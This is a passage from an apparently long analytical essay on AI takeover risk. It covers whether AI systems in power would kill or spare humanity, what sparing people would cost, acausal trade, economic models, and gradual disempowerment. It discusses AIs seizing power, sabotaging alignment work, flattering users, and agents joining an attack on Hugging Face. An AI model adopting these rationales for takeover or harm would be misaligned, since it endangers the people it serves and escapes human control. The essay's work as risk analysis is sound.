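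Rotterdam is a less helpful example than the Observatory suggests. It shows that a conqueror can take a country without killing many people, but the Dutch surrendered to an enemy whose army was already in their country and whose rule they could expect to survive. People who believed that an AI meant to exterminate them would have less reason to give up. The occupation also ended after five years because Germany's other enemies defeated it, while the Observatory's argument requires permanent control.

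Some historical evidence supports the idea that control makes killing easier. States have murdered enormous numbers of people with simple technology once the victims were in their power. But some of the people they targeted usually survived, often because they escaped across a border or because an outside army stopped the killing. Nazi Germany murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews before the Allies defeated it. If AI systems ruled the entire world, people would have no border to escape across and no outside army to stop the killing.

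It is hard to say how long such rule would last. Suppose people had a 1% chance each year of regaining control, perhaps because the ruling systems fell out with each other or made a serious mistake. Their chance of succeeding at least once in a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so an extermination that took that long would probably fail. An AI that wanted everyone dead would therefore have a reason to move faster, though it could still take decades, whereas RAND's attacker has weeks or months. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, people would have only about a 1% chance of regaining control in a century, and the AI would have little need to hurry.

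The obstacles RAND describes are therefore good evidence against a successful surprise attack by an AI that still depends on people, but poor evidence about what could happen after a permanent takeover. Vermeer's recommended precautions include reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more carefully for new diseases. These would make a sudden attack harder, but they would do little to restrain an AI that already ran the arsenals, chemical plants and laboratories.

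## Whether an AI in power would let people live

Suppose AI systems have taken over the world. They run the arsenals, factories and power stations, they no longer need human workers because machines do that work, and nobody can switch them off. Whether people survive would then depend on the AI systems' goals and on how much the systems would have to give up to leave people alone.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt describes three ways people could die. AI systems might kill them to gain or keep power. They might kill them as a side effect of industrial growth, for instance by overheating the planet. They might also want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it would amount to killing them.

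An AI has the most reason to kill people for power when it is barely strong enough to win, because survivors could still threaten it. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. With more rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would gain from starting a pandemic.

A takeover need not kill so many people. In a discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt pointed out that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Others replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and worry about foreign sanctions, while an AI need not care about either. They are probably right, so coups are weak evidence. Greenblatt's better example is the *AI 2027* scenario, in which killing people early would only have provoked resistance, and by the time the AI does kill them, their deaths make almost no difference to its hold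 on power.

An AI seems less likely to actively want to kill people. People are prominent in the material an AI learns from, so training could give it preferences about them, and Greenblatt mentions an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. An AI might also hurt people to pressure another party that cares about them. Greenblatt expects these motives to cause only a small share of deaths, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably end up caring about something less specific than the people who happen to be alive.

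Most of the argument is about industrial growth, where an AI could kill everyone without having anything against them.

### Soares's case

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) considers an AI that doesn't care about people either way. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also store energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre would release about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. With more energy, an AI could think faster or launch space probes sooner, and so reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of range.

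Soares says an AI could use Earth's resources as well as mine asteroids, even though Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe. An indifferent AI would use up the living world as long as this yielded more energy than it took. It could also kill everyone without touching Earth, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and letting the planet freeze.

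Even if people were no threat themselves, they might also build a second superintelligence, which could be a serious rival. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever. Being useful wouldn't protect people for long either. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them too, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one.

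When readers objected, Soares stressed that the essay explains only why an AI with no concern for people would kill them. It doesn't argue that a real AI would have no such concern.

Even an indifferent AI would gain little from the energy stored in living things. If Soares's figure is right, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in ten days. The Sun gives off that much in less than a thousandth of a second.

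Industrial growth is more dangerous. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI economy started at today's level, doubled its energy use every year, and ran on nuclear fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet, its waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight in less than 13 years. Earth would have to become roughly 50°C hotter to radiate it all away, and farming would fail long before then. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, also thought the by-products of rapid industrialisation were a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere.

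### The price of sparing people

Christiano also wanted the argument put in numbers, and guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. That gain is so small that even a tiny preference about people would decide whether the AI killed them. Christiano's main complaint was that Soares had not dealt with whether an AI would have such a preference. Greenblatt's estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing people is similar, and most of that loss comes from delay.

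The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters for everyone. It would then pause its most destructive work, move people into the shelters and carry on. Greenblatt estimates that this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping Earth habitable by doing more of the building in space might take up to three years, but probably less than one.

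A delay costs resources because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually get to galaxies that are now about 16 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light-year closer. Volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the share of the reachable universe that is lost is about three times the share of the distance:

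share lost per year of delay ≈ 3 × (1 ÷ 16 billion) ≈ 1 in 5 billion

A month's delay would reduce the AI's resources by about 1 part in 64 billion, and even a three-year delay would reduce them by less than 1 part in a billion. Greenblatt's estimate therefore holds for an AI that has no preference about when it receives its resources.

Looking after people would add very little to the AI's losses. Greenblatt thinks the AI would lose far less even by giving humanity its own star than it would from the initial delay. The AI would also have to stop people from building a rival, but one participant in the discussion of Soares's essay pointed out that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. Soares's worry about rivals therefore applies mainly to the early period, when the AI is still weak.

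To see how little concern would be enough, suppose humanity's yearly output is $100 trillion. A billionth of that is $100,000, and a trillionth is $100. Christiano notes that people willingly spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on many goals, such as preserving the environment. He still thought a takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues against a cruder version of the argument. Some enthusiasts for fast AI progress say that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is about $77, using Yudkowsky's figure of $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he would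 hardly miss it, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take up so little of the Sun's light.

This is a good answer to the enthusiasts, but Christiano and Greenblatt don't rely only on how small a share of an AI's resources it would take to spare people. They agree that an AI with no reason to spare people wouldn't do so, however little it took. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. The three disagree about whether an AI would have even a slight desire for people to live.

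### Traces of training

Today's AI models learn from human writing, which is full of concern for people, and companies then train them to be considerate. Some of that concern might survive in an AI whose main goals had gone wrong. Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that many routes could lead an AI to care a little about the civilisation that made it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) compares such an AI to people who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want to let the octopuses die out if saving them took few resources and carried no risk.

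Humans have driven many species to extinction, but often because saving them would have meant giving up land or income. They also protect some animals they have no use for. This is encouraging, although humans are only one example and AI systems develop very differently.

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that would last as it grew more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. One reason, given in the essay *niceness is unnatural*, is that human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved. A very different mind probably wouldn't share those details, and people might not recognize its version of kindness as kindness at all.

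Some of Greenblatt's critics add that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would have prevented the takeover. This doesn't seem to follow, because training might leave an AI with a real but weak dislike of killing people, along with much stronger goals that led it to seize power. A few agents refused to join the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that training had left some scruples, though not strong enough ones to stop the rest. It is harder to say whether such scruples would stop an AI from killing people when sparing them would barely hinder its other goals, because nobody has seen an AI make that choice.

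### Payment from other parties

An AI with no concern for people might spare them if somebody else gave it something in return. It might keep people, or detailed scans of their brains, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which each party does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same, even though the two can't communicate or affect each other. For example, a human civilisation that had kept control of its AI might reward AIs that spare people, and an AI somewhere else might spare people because it predicted the reward.

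Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity aligns AI and spreads through space, it should run many simulations of worlds in which an AI has just taken over, realistic enough to fool an AI at that stage. Any simulated AI that left people alone and altered itself so that it would never harm them would receive ten real planets, while any other would get at most a computer to run on.

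An AI that took over the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing people gains ten planets if the AI is in a simulation and costs one planet, Earth, if it isn't. For an AI that simply wants as many planets as possible, sparing people is worthwhile if

10p > 1 − p

which means that p must be more than 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward were 100 planets, 1% would be enough.

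One of Soares's several objections to such schemes is that the civilisations able to pay might be extremely rare. If humanity could survive only by winning 75 coin tosses in a row, there would be about 4 × 10^22 losing worlds for every winning one, and the winners could hardly offer a single star for each loser. Matolcsi thinks humanity's chances are nowhere near that bad. Soares also suspects that the survivors would rather keep the planets for their own use. Matolcsi replies that only some of them would need to pay, and promises to be one of those who do.

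Another difficulty, which came up in the discussion of Greenblatt's estimates, is that an AI expecting unseen buyers has to consider what all of them want. Some might pay for a frozen copy of humanity but not care whether people stay alive and free. Greenblatt still thinks somebody would probably pay to keep people alive. But the AI would also have to take the possibility of such buyers seriously before it killed anyone, and no one can test whether it would. Even Greenblatt, who finds arguments from trade plausible, wrote in a comment on Soares's essay that it would be "totally insane" to depend on them.

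### Impatience, competition and neglect

Only a patient AI would lose little by sparing people. Suppose an AI values what it gets 5% less for every year it has to wait. Delaying by a month to spare people would then lose it about 0.4% of everything it hoped for, which is more than 200 million times a patient AI's loss and enough to outweigh a slight concern for people.

Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of the reward would come too late to interest them, and more likely to accept a deal from people. This is convincing for an AI that cares only about next week, but less so for one that discounts the future at 5% a year. Many human investors discount at that rate and still pursue very ambitious plans.

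Even a short delay could put a patient AI at a serious disadvantage if it has competitors. If two AIs have equal industries that double in size every month, and one stops growing for a month to move people into shelters, the other becomes twice as big. The first AI's share of the total falls from a half to a third, and it might lose everything in a war. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

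The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, so that neither lost its share. But they would have to trust each other, and at least one would have to care enough about people to propose the pause. European empires often divided up land by treaty without giving its inhabitants a say.

An AI might also never get around to keeping people alive. Greenblatt says people and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny tasks that take few resources but are unrelated to their other work. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and he thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely.

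### Concern for something other than living people

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could care slightly about people and still do nothing that people would want. They compare this to the way people care about nature. Many people who love wildlife would gladly get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might similarly alter them to suit its own taste.

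In their other examples, an AI might grant every human wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might decide that all living things count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might scan everyone's brain and leave the digital copies to themselves on a computer in space, where the first copy to master the system would become a permanent dictator. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the same site, suggests that an AI that valued people as relics might keep only records or preserved brains.

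These examples weaken the hope of a good future more than the hope of survival. In other cases on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, the AI governs people forever by the values of the 2020s, pushes their development in a direction it prefers, or gives them a small world where they can indulge their cruelty as well as their kindness. People would be alive in all of these cases, although many might hate their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the cases as illustrations rather than forecasts, and mostly expect an AI not to care about people.

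Greenblatt thinks that concern for people could naturally include respect for what they want. An AI that wanted to help people would then have a reason not to scan their brains and discard their bodies if they objected. He estimates that scanning might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources and that keeping people physically alive would use somewhat more, though still a very small share. In the later discussion, he said the two options might delay the AI by similar amounts, since it would have to round people up either way.

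His critics answered that "what people want" can mean many things, and that an AI much more intelligent than people might give human objections about as much weight as people give a tree's. They also disagreed about which outcomes to call death. Greenblatt counts scanning people without their consent as killing them unless they would be fine with it on reflection. Someone who thinks a digital copy of a person isn't that person would count more deaths.

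### A slight preference or a slight share

Another of Greenblatt's critics argued that an AI that slightly liked having people around might still give them nothing, because it would always have something better to do with the resources. The critic compared it to somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. If there are enough peaches, that person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

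Losing 1 part in 64 billion to a month's delay would still be a large loss in absolute terms. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion, so the AI would lose about a sixteenth of a galaxy, or some 6 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion. An AI whose only aim was to fill as much space as possible with things it valued would spare people only if it valued them more than whatever it could build around those stars.

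A different kind of AI might divide its resources among its goals in fixed proportions, however rich it became. If it gave even a billionth of those resources to human survival, people would live. Greenblatt says he has this kind of caring in mind. One critic called it an "absolutely bonkers thing to claim" about a superintelligence, since humans may think this way only because they struggle to grasp very large numbers. Another pointed out that human survival might have to compete with countless other minor interests of the AI, which could together outweigh it.

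The critics are right that even if keeping people alive would take only a small fraction of an AI's resources, we can't tell whether it would do so without knowing how it makes choices. But they tend to assume that it cares only about how matter ends up arranged. Greenblatt notes that even people with fairly utilitarian views, who judge actions by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Most of them would consider the killing forbidden, whatever they gained from it. An AI might learn a similar rule in training, and then it wouldn't kill everyone no matter how many stars it could gain. However, an AI that had taken over the world would already have broken many of the rules its developers tried to teach it.

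### Cooperating with people, avoiding them or ignoring them

Some researchers draw hope from biology, where powerful animals often live alongside weaker ones without wiping them out. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young ones alone, perhaps because the monkeys' presence makes it easier to catch rodents. People look after bees, which pollinate their crops. They swim away from jellyfish and hardly think about plankton.

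By analogy, a misaligned AI would cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them more often than it would exterminate them. Greater ability alone gives an AI no reason to prefer killing people, because it makes cooperating with them or working around them easier as well as killing them.

The analogy's obvious weakness is that people have destroyed many species without thinking about them, for instance by clearing rainforest. Ignored species are safe only where nobody wants to build. If an AI's industry covered the planet or blocked the Sun, people would have no such place. Cooperation with an AI would also depend on people having something to offer it.

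Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues on economic grounds that an AI in power could have reason to let people live. The AI in his model wants zinc, which people own, and doesn't care about their welfare. If people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes only as much as they will accept without leaving. If they can do neither, a patient AI taxes them but doesn't take everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more.

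Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it could collect every year in tax. Let δ be the value it places on a payment next year compared with the same payment now. It does better by taxing when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the AI prefers to tax when δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI that can expect to exist for a very long time might well be that patient. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

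But his result depends on s being small, meaning that the AI's income falls after it takes everything. Suppose the AI could replace the people with machines that produced 60 a year from the same land. Then δ would have to be at least 70/40, or 1.75, which is impossible because δ is always less than 1. The AI would do better to take everything however patient it was, and a more patient AI would gain more from replacing people.

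Thompson expects human work to remain useful because of comparative advantage, which means that even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. A superintelligence might leave zinc to people and work on harder problems itself. In the essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky replies that the principle applies only if both parties exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars appeared, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay. People need land, food and sunlight, and an AI might get more from using those for machines.

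Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take people's zinc. People could refuse to produce more than they need for themselves, leaving little to steal. The AI would then either pay for zinc in advance or ignore them. This would work against an AI that wanted their future output, but not against one that wanted the land they lived on.

People might instead bargain with AI systems before the takeover, while the systems still needed them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on their book's website, that people would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Thompson notes that rulers sometimes limit their own power because their subjects invest more when they feel safe, but this gives an AI a reason to keep its promises only while it profits from what people produce. After that, it would need another reason, such as a goal of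 keeping its word, some concern for the people it had promised, or an expectation that somebody else would reward it.

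## Losing power without being killed

If AI systems took over the world but let people live, a small town might look much as it does now. People could marry, keep shops, go to church and elect a council to decide local matters such as parking. But they could not vote the AI systems out, build an AI to rival them, or stop them from building a power plant next to the school.

People's freedom would depend on what the rulers wanted from them. Bales points out that an AI system trying to prevent human resistance might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. A system seeking human labour could get rich and hire people. People could still build decent lives under either policy. A system with unlimited aims, like the money-making one in Bales's example, might leave them much less freedom.

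Mild rulers could also change their minds, and nobody could stop them. Some philosophers therefore say that rulers who could control people against their interests dominate them, even if they never use that power. In this sense, a landlord who can evict a tenant tomorrow dominates her, however kind the landlord is. Bales adds that AI systems that cared about people might set up institutions to restrain other AI systems. People would then have rights but would rely on AI systems to enforce them.

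Conquered peoples have often kept some leverage because their rulers depended on their work. British rule in India relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so a mutiny or a boycott could seriously damage it. AI rulers whose robots did all the work would not depend on people in this way. People could also lose this leverage without being conquered, if machines gradually took over the work that governments and companies need them to do.

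### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that steady progress in AI could cost humanity its influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. They reason that states, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. If AI supplies the labour, taxes, consent and attention that people supply now, these institutions will face less pressure to serve people. The idea reached mainstream news in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

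Companies need workers, and they have a reason to make what workers want because workers have wages to spend. If machines do the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff loses business to one that doesn't. As wages disappear, more of the economy's output goes to whoever owns the machines, and to building chips and power stations for them. People also lose their say in everyday decisions, such as who gets a loan, because AI systems can make them faster.

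Songs, news, religions and political ideas have always needed people to create them and pass them on. A belief that made its followers stop growing food would have died out with them. AI could keep such a belief going by producing endless material for it, and could learn which material each person finds hardest to resist. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to compete with people as companions, which would give it the kind of influence over opinions that friends and family have now.

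Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. This gives citizens some power between elections, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd and officials may resign or talk to a newspaper. Replacing these people with AI systems that obeyed every order would remove that check.

The change in taxation is the easiest to quantify. A hypothetical country collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion from wages and workers' spending and the rest from company profits. If a tenth of the workers emigrate, the treasury loses about $8 billion. Spending on schools and clinics recovers part of its cost because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax.

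Twenty years later, AI does most of the work and the country collects $300 billion in tax. Five companies that run data centres and automated factories pay $285 billion of it, and everyone else pays $15 billion. The treasury now loses 0.5% of its revenue if a tenth of the people leave, but 19% if one of the five companies does. A new school brings in almost no future tax, while a new data centre brings in a great deal, so the finance minister has a strong reason to give the data centre priority for land, water and meetings.

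The government might still build the school. Voters could demand it, ministers might want it anyway, and the country could afford it more easily than before. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Many other oil states have never become democracies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, compares the risk to an "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists see in such countries. Norway is encouraging, but it still needs Norwegians to work, and most of its public revenue does not come from oil.

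People who lose influence in one part of society usually use another part to recover it. Workers whose wages fall can vote for higher taxes on profits, and voters whose government ignores them can organise protests. Kulveit and colleagues think these remedies could fail together. The five companies could answer a proposed tax by threatening to leave and by paying for a campaign against it. If the campaign succeeded, they would have more money for the next one. The state could also use AI to watch its critics and shape public opinion, which would make protests harder to organise. People could lose power this way without losing a war, or even noticing that humans no longer controlled an important decision.

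### What people would see beforehand

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse permanently.

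Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust almost everything they see, and criminals have turned household devices into botnets. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into wars.

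This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy could grow the whole time. The three accounts therefore suggest different warning signs:

| Account | What people might see beforehand | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Society looks healthy, but AI systems rapidly gain abilities, acquire computers and money, and evade oversight | A sudden catastrophe |
| Accumulative | Repeated crises in security, markets and public trust, each with a weaker recovery | Collapse after a further shock |
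| Gradual disempowerment | Growing wealth, a falling share of income from work, and officials who approve AI decisions they can't assess | Possibly no clear moment at all |

Nobody could tell from a single sign whether a decisive catastrophe was approaching or a long series of disruptions was under way. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, could be part of either. Trust in institutions can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. It would be more informative to track measures over several years, such as how long power grids take to recover from attacks or how often officials reject an AI system's advice.

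Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the development of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. For accumulating risks, she wants a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is a better argument for disaster than for permanent collapse. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that today's world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Most economies recovered from the COVID-19 shock enough to be growing again within a year or so of the first lockdowns.

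### Ownership

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic argument. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the AI systems. If the systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, companies could quickly make more systems, and competition might push those wages down to little more than the cost of running a system. Governments could also tax AI earnings at over 50% and give the money to people.

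The essay makes a similar point about culture. AI might produce nearly everything people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to pay for. Some would choose badly and suffer for it, and others might then copy those who were doing well.

On this view, humanity keeps power, but a few people end up with almost all of it. According to the essay, it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies could all lose control when they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Cooperation would also be easier because there would be few of them and they would deal with one another repeatedly. If developers had solved alignment, everyone losing power would be, by the essay's estimate, about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

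This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose their influence. But if a dozen people ruled, the other eight billion might have no more say than they would under AI.

Defenders of the theory can answer that owners might control very little in practice. Suppose one company has its directors approve every large decision, which takes a week, while a competitor lets its AI decide within a minute. The competitor will usually win contracts, so the first company's directors have a reason to stop checking. According to the essay, an owner could tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never look at what it did, and still collect the profits. That works only if the AI remains loyal when nobody is watching. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how well developers can align AI and whether owners can verify that it is aligned.

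Ownership also depends on somebody enforcing it. Samurai families in Japan drew hereditary stipends from the state. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, and three years later it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds, which left many of them poor. Some rebelled in 1877, and a largely conscript army defeated them. British dukes lost most of their political power over the following century, but a few are still among the richest people in the country. Courts protected everyone's property, including theirs, which suggests that human owners would be safest if they secured similar protection before AI replaced them.

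### Votes, law and advice

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, considers gradual disempowerment as an objection. It replies that the remedy is political, because people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests that taxes might distort the behaviour of AI less than that of people. A person who keeps less of each dollar may choose to work less and have more leisure, which an AI may not want. If so, a government could raise a lot of money by taxing AI and pay it to people who had lost their jobs.

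Votes matter less if AI also shapes what people vote on. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents already write some of the law, and expects them to write more of it. AI would then increasingly help to decide the laws that are supposed to restrain it. Voters could still throw out a government that cut their pensions, because they would notice the cut. They would find it much harder to object to many small changes in company law that together moved power away from them.

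*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone might have an AI to represent their political interests and explain which of many changes matter. The essay also argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

But the same essay describes how this could go wrong. In its scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller companies that adapt the leading companies' models for customers. Customers prefer an assistant that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies sell more assistants like that. People who let their AI systems pursue the systems' own pointless projects get ahead of their neighbours, and then adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable. People who insist on honest advice become a shrinking minority.

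This version requires only that AI be slightly unreliable and that customers not mind enough to stop using it. No AI has to plot against people. The essay argues that such a halfway state is unlikely to last, because millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment the whole time. They might solve it, or they might turn out to be deliberately sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

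### Resistance and dependence

People might also resist losing power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would counteract it. In their accounts, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects political conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people it has pushed aside.

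History gives some support for this. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union's labour protections and regulation might soften the shock, and China's Communist Party could restrict AI for its own reasons. That makes it less likely that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues describe it.

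The machine breakers lost, however, and the British government needed thousands of soldiers to stop them, whereas a later government might be able to use machines. Resistance therefore has the best chance while people's work is still valuable, which is probably before most of them feel that they have lost much. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* instead suggests that, because the process is slow, most of the work on the problem can be left until later, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. That would be sensible if people kept the ability to act on what they learned, but under the theory they might lose that ability.

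A further objection is that depending on a machine is different from losing power to it. Patients, for example, rely on surgeons without being ruled by them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in real life, says that deferring to AI is not in itself a problem, but becomes one if it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* goes further and argues that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI.

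Under Sienicki and Sienicki's test, delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. For example, a city that depends on an AI system to run its water supply keeps its power if the council can hire another supplier and its engineers still know how to run the pumps. If the engineers retire, nobody trains new ones and the other suppliers close, the council has to accept whatever terms the remaining supplier sets, even though the water is as clean as before. Applying the same test to armies, courts and power grids would show more about disempowerment than counting how many tasks AI performs.

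### Whether survivors would stay safe

A disempowered humanity might regain power, stay powerless or die out. Suppose that each year it had a 0.5% chance of regaining power and a 0.5% chance of extinction. After a century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of still being alive but powerless, a 32% chance of having regained power and a 32% chance of being extinct. If recovery were impossible but the yearly risk of extinction stayed the same, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 years.

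These rates are invented, and the risk need not stay constant. Competent AI rulers that wanted to keep people alive could protect them from asteroids, plagues and one another, and might keep them safer than they are now. But people could do nothing if those rulers stopped wanting to protect them or were replaced by a more aggressive system.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that the slow loss of influence would probably end in extinction. In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech* (2024), Critch gives a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems and die out as a result. Critch gives a further 50% chance that people avoid this but gradually hand the Earth over to AI, through a process Critch calls industrial dehumanization, and die out anyway, most likely between 2040 and 2050.

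In this scenario, ordinary automation continues until machines are self-sufficient. A mine sells metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. The machine economy then no longer needs people as workers or customers, and it can keep growing while the part of the economy that provides people with food and medical care shrinks.

Machines don't need food, drinkable water or a mild climate, so their industries have no reason of their own to preserve them. Suppose a field earns its owner $500 a year from wheat, and the owner accepts an automated company's offer of $5,000 to cover it with solar panels. As more owners do the same, wheat becomes scarce and its price rises. The higher price should persuade some owners to keep farming, but only while people can afford it, and by then most people have no wages. People could die this way even if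 no AI system wanted them dead. Critch expects the deaths to come from pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three.

Critch thinks humanity's loss of power requires some people to accept that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes, an attitude called "successionism". Critch expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it until they die too. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are already successionists. Making AI obedient would not help, because it would obey successionists too.

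Those percentages come from conversations rather than a survey. In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that most people with economic or political power would strongly oppose human extinction. The reader added that if machines took decades to displace people, the signs would be hard to miss, and AI could help governments agree on what was happening and what to do. Another reader doubted that the slow route would have time to matter, since AI advanced enough to run every industry could probably kill people much faster in other ways.

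The first objection is stronger than it may seem, because keeping people alive would be cheap for such an economy. Feeding eight billion people at $1,000 a year each would cost $8 trillion a year, less than 0.01% of the output of a machine economy 1,000 times the size of today's. Owners with even a 1% share could feed everybody many times over, so it wouldn't matter much if all the other owners were successionists.

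However, money can't buy a habitable planet if waste heat from everyone else's industry is ruining it, so the few owners who cared would need the power to make the others stop. Whether people survive therefore depends heavily on how much influence they keep. A society that still governed its industries would shut some of them down when harvests began to fail, but it couldn't do this if it had lost control of them.

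Critch proposes protecting industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. These industries have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, and could lobby for laws that do so. Critch wants humanity to act as a special interest group with lasting influence over regulation, and helped to found a healthcare company partly for this reason. Critch also calls for a permanent agreement between countries to put these industries first and restrain competition that would push people out.

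One reader asked how people could keep this influence over regulation without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that to survive, humans must almost by definition keep some economic or political power over machines. Another reader expected anything made specifically for humans to become tiny compared with industries that machines can expand at will. Patients have some influence over a hospital as customers, but they need money to remain customers, so Critch's plan depends on the same ownership and taxes that the critics of gradual disempowerment rely on.

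Other measures would act more directly on the causes of death. Governments could agree on limits to industrial heat and pollution, reserve land and water for growing food, and keep the ability to shut down factories that break the rules. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure how much influence people still have and to limit how much AI acquires. Such rules would be easiest to pass while governments still depend on people's work and taxes. Enforcement could not rely entirely on the AI systems the rules restrain.

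## What the probability estimates say

Some researchers who have tried to put a number on human extinction give the chance that AI will cause it. Others assume that AI systems have already taken over and estimate the chance that everybody would then die. A formula connects the two:

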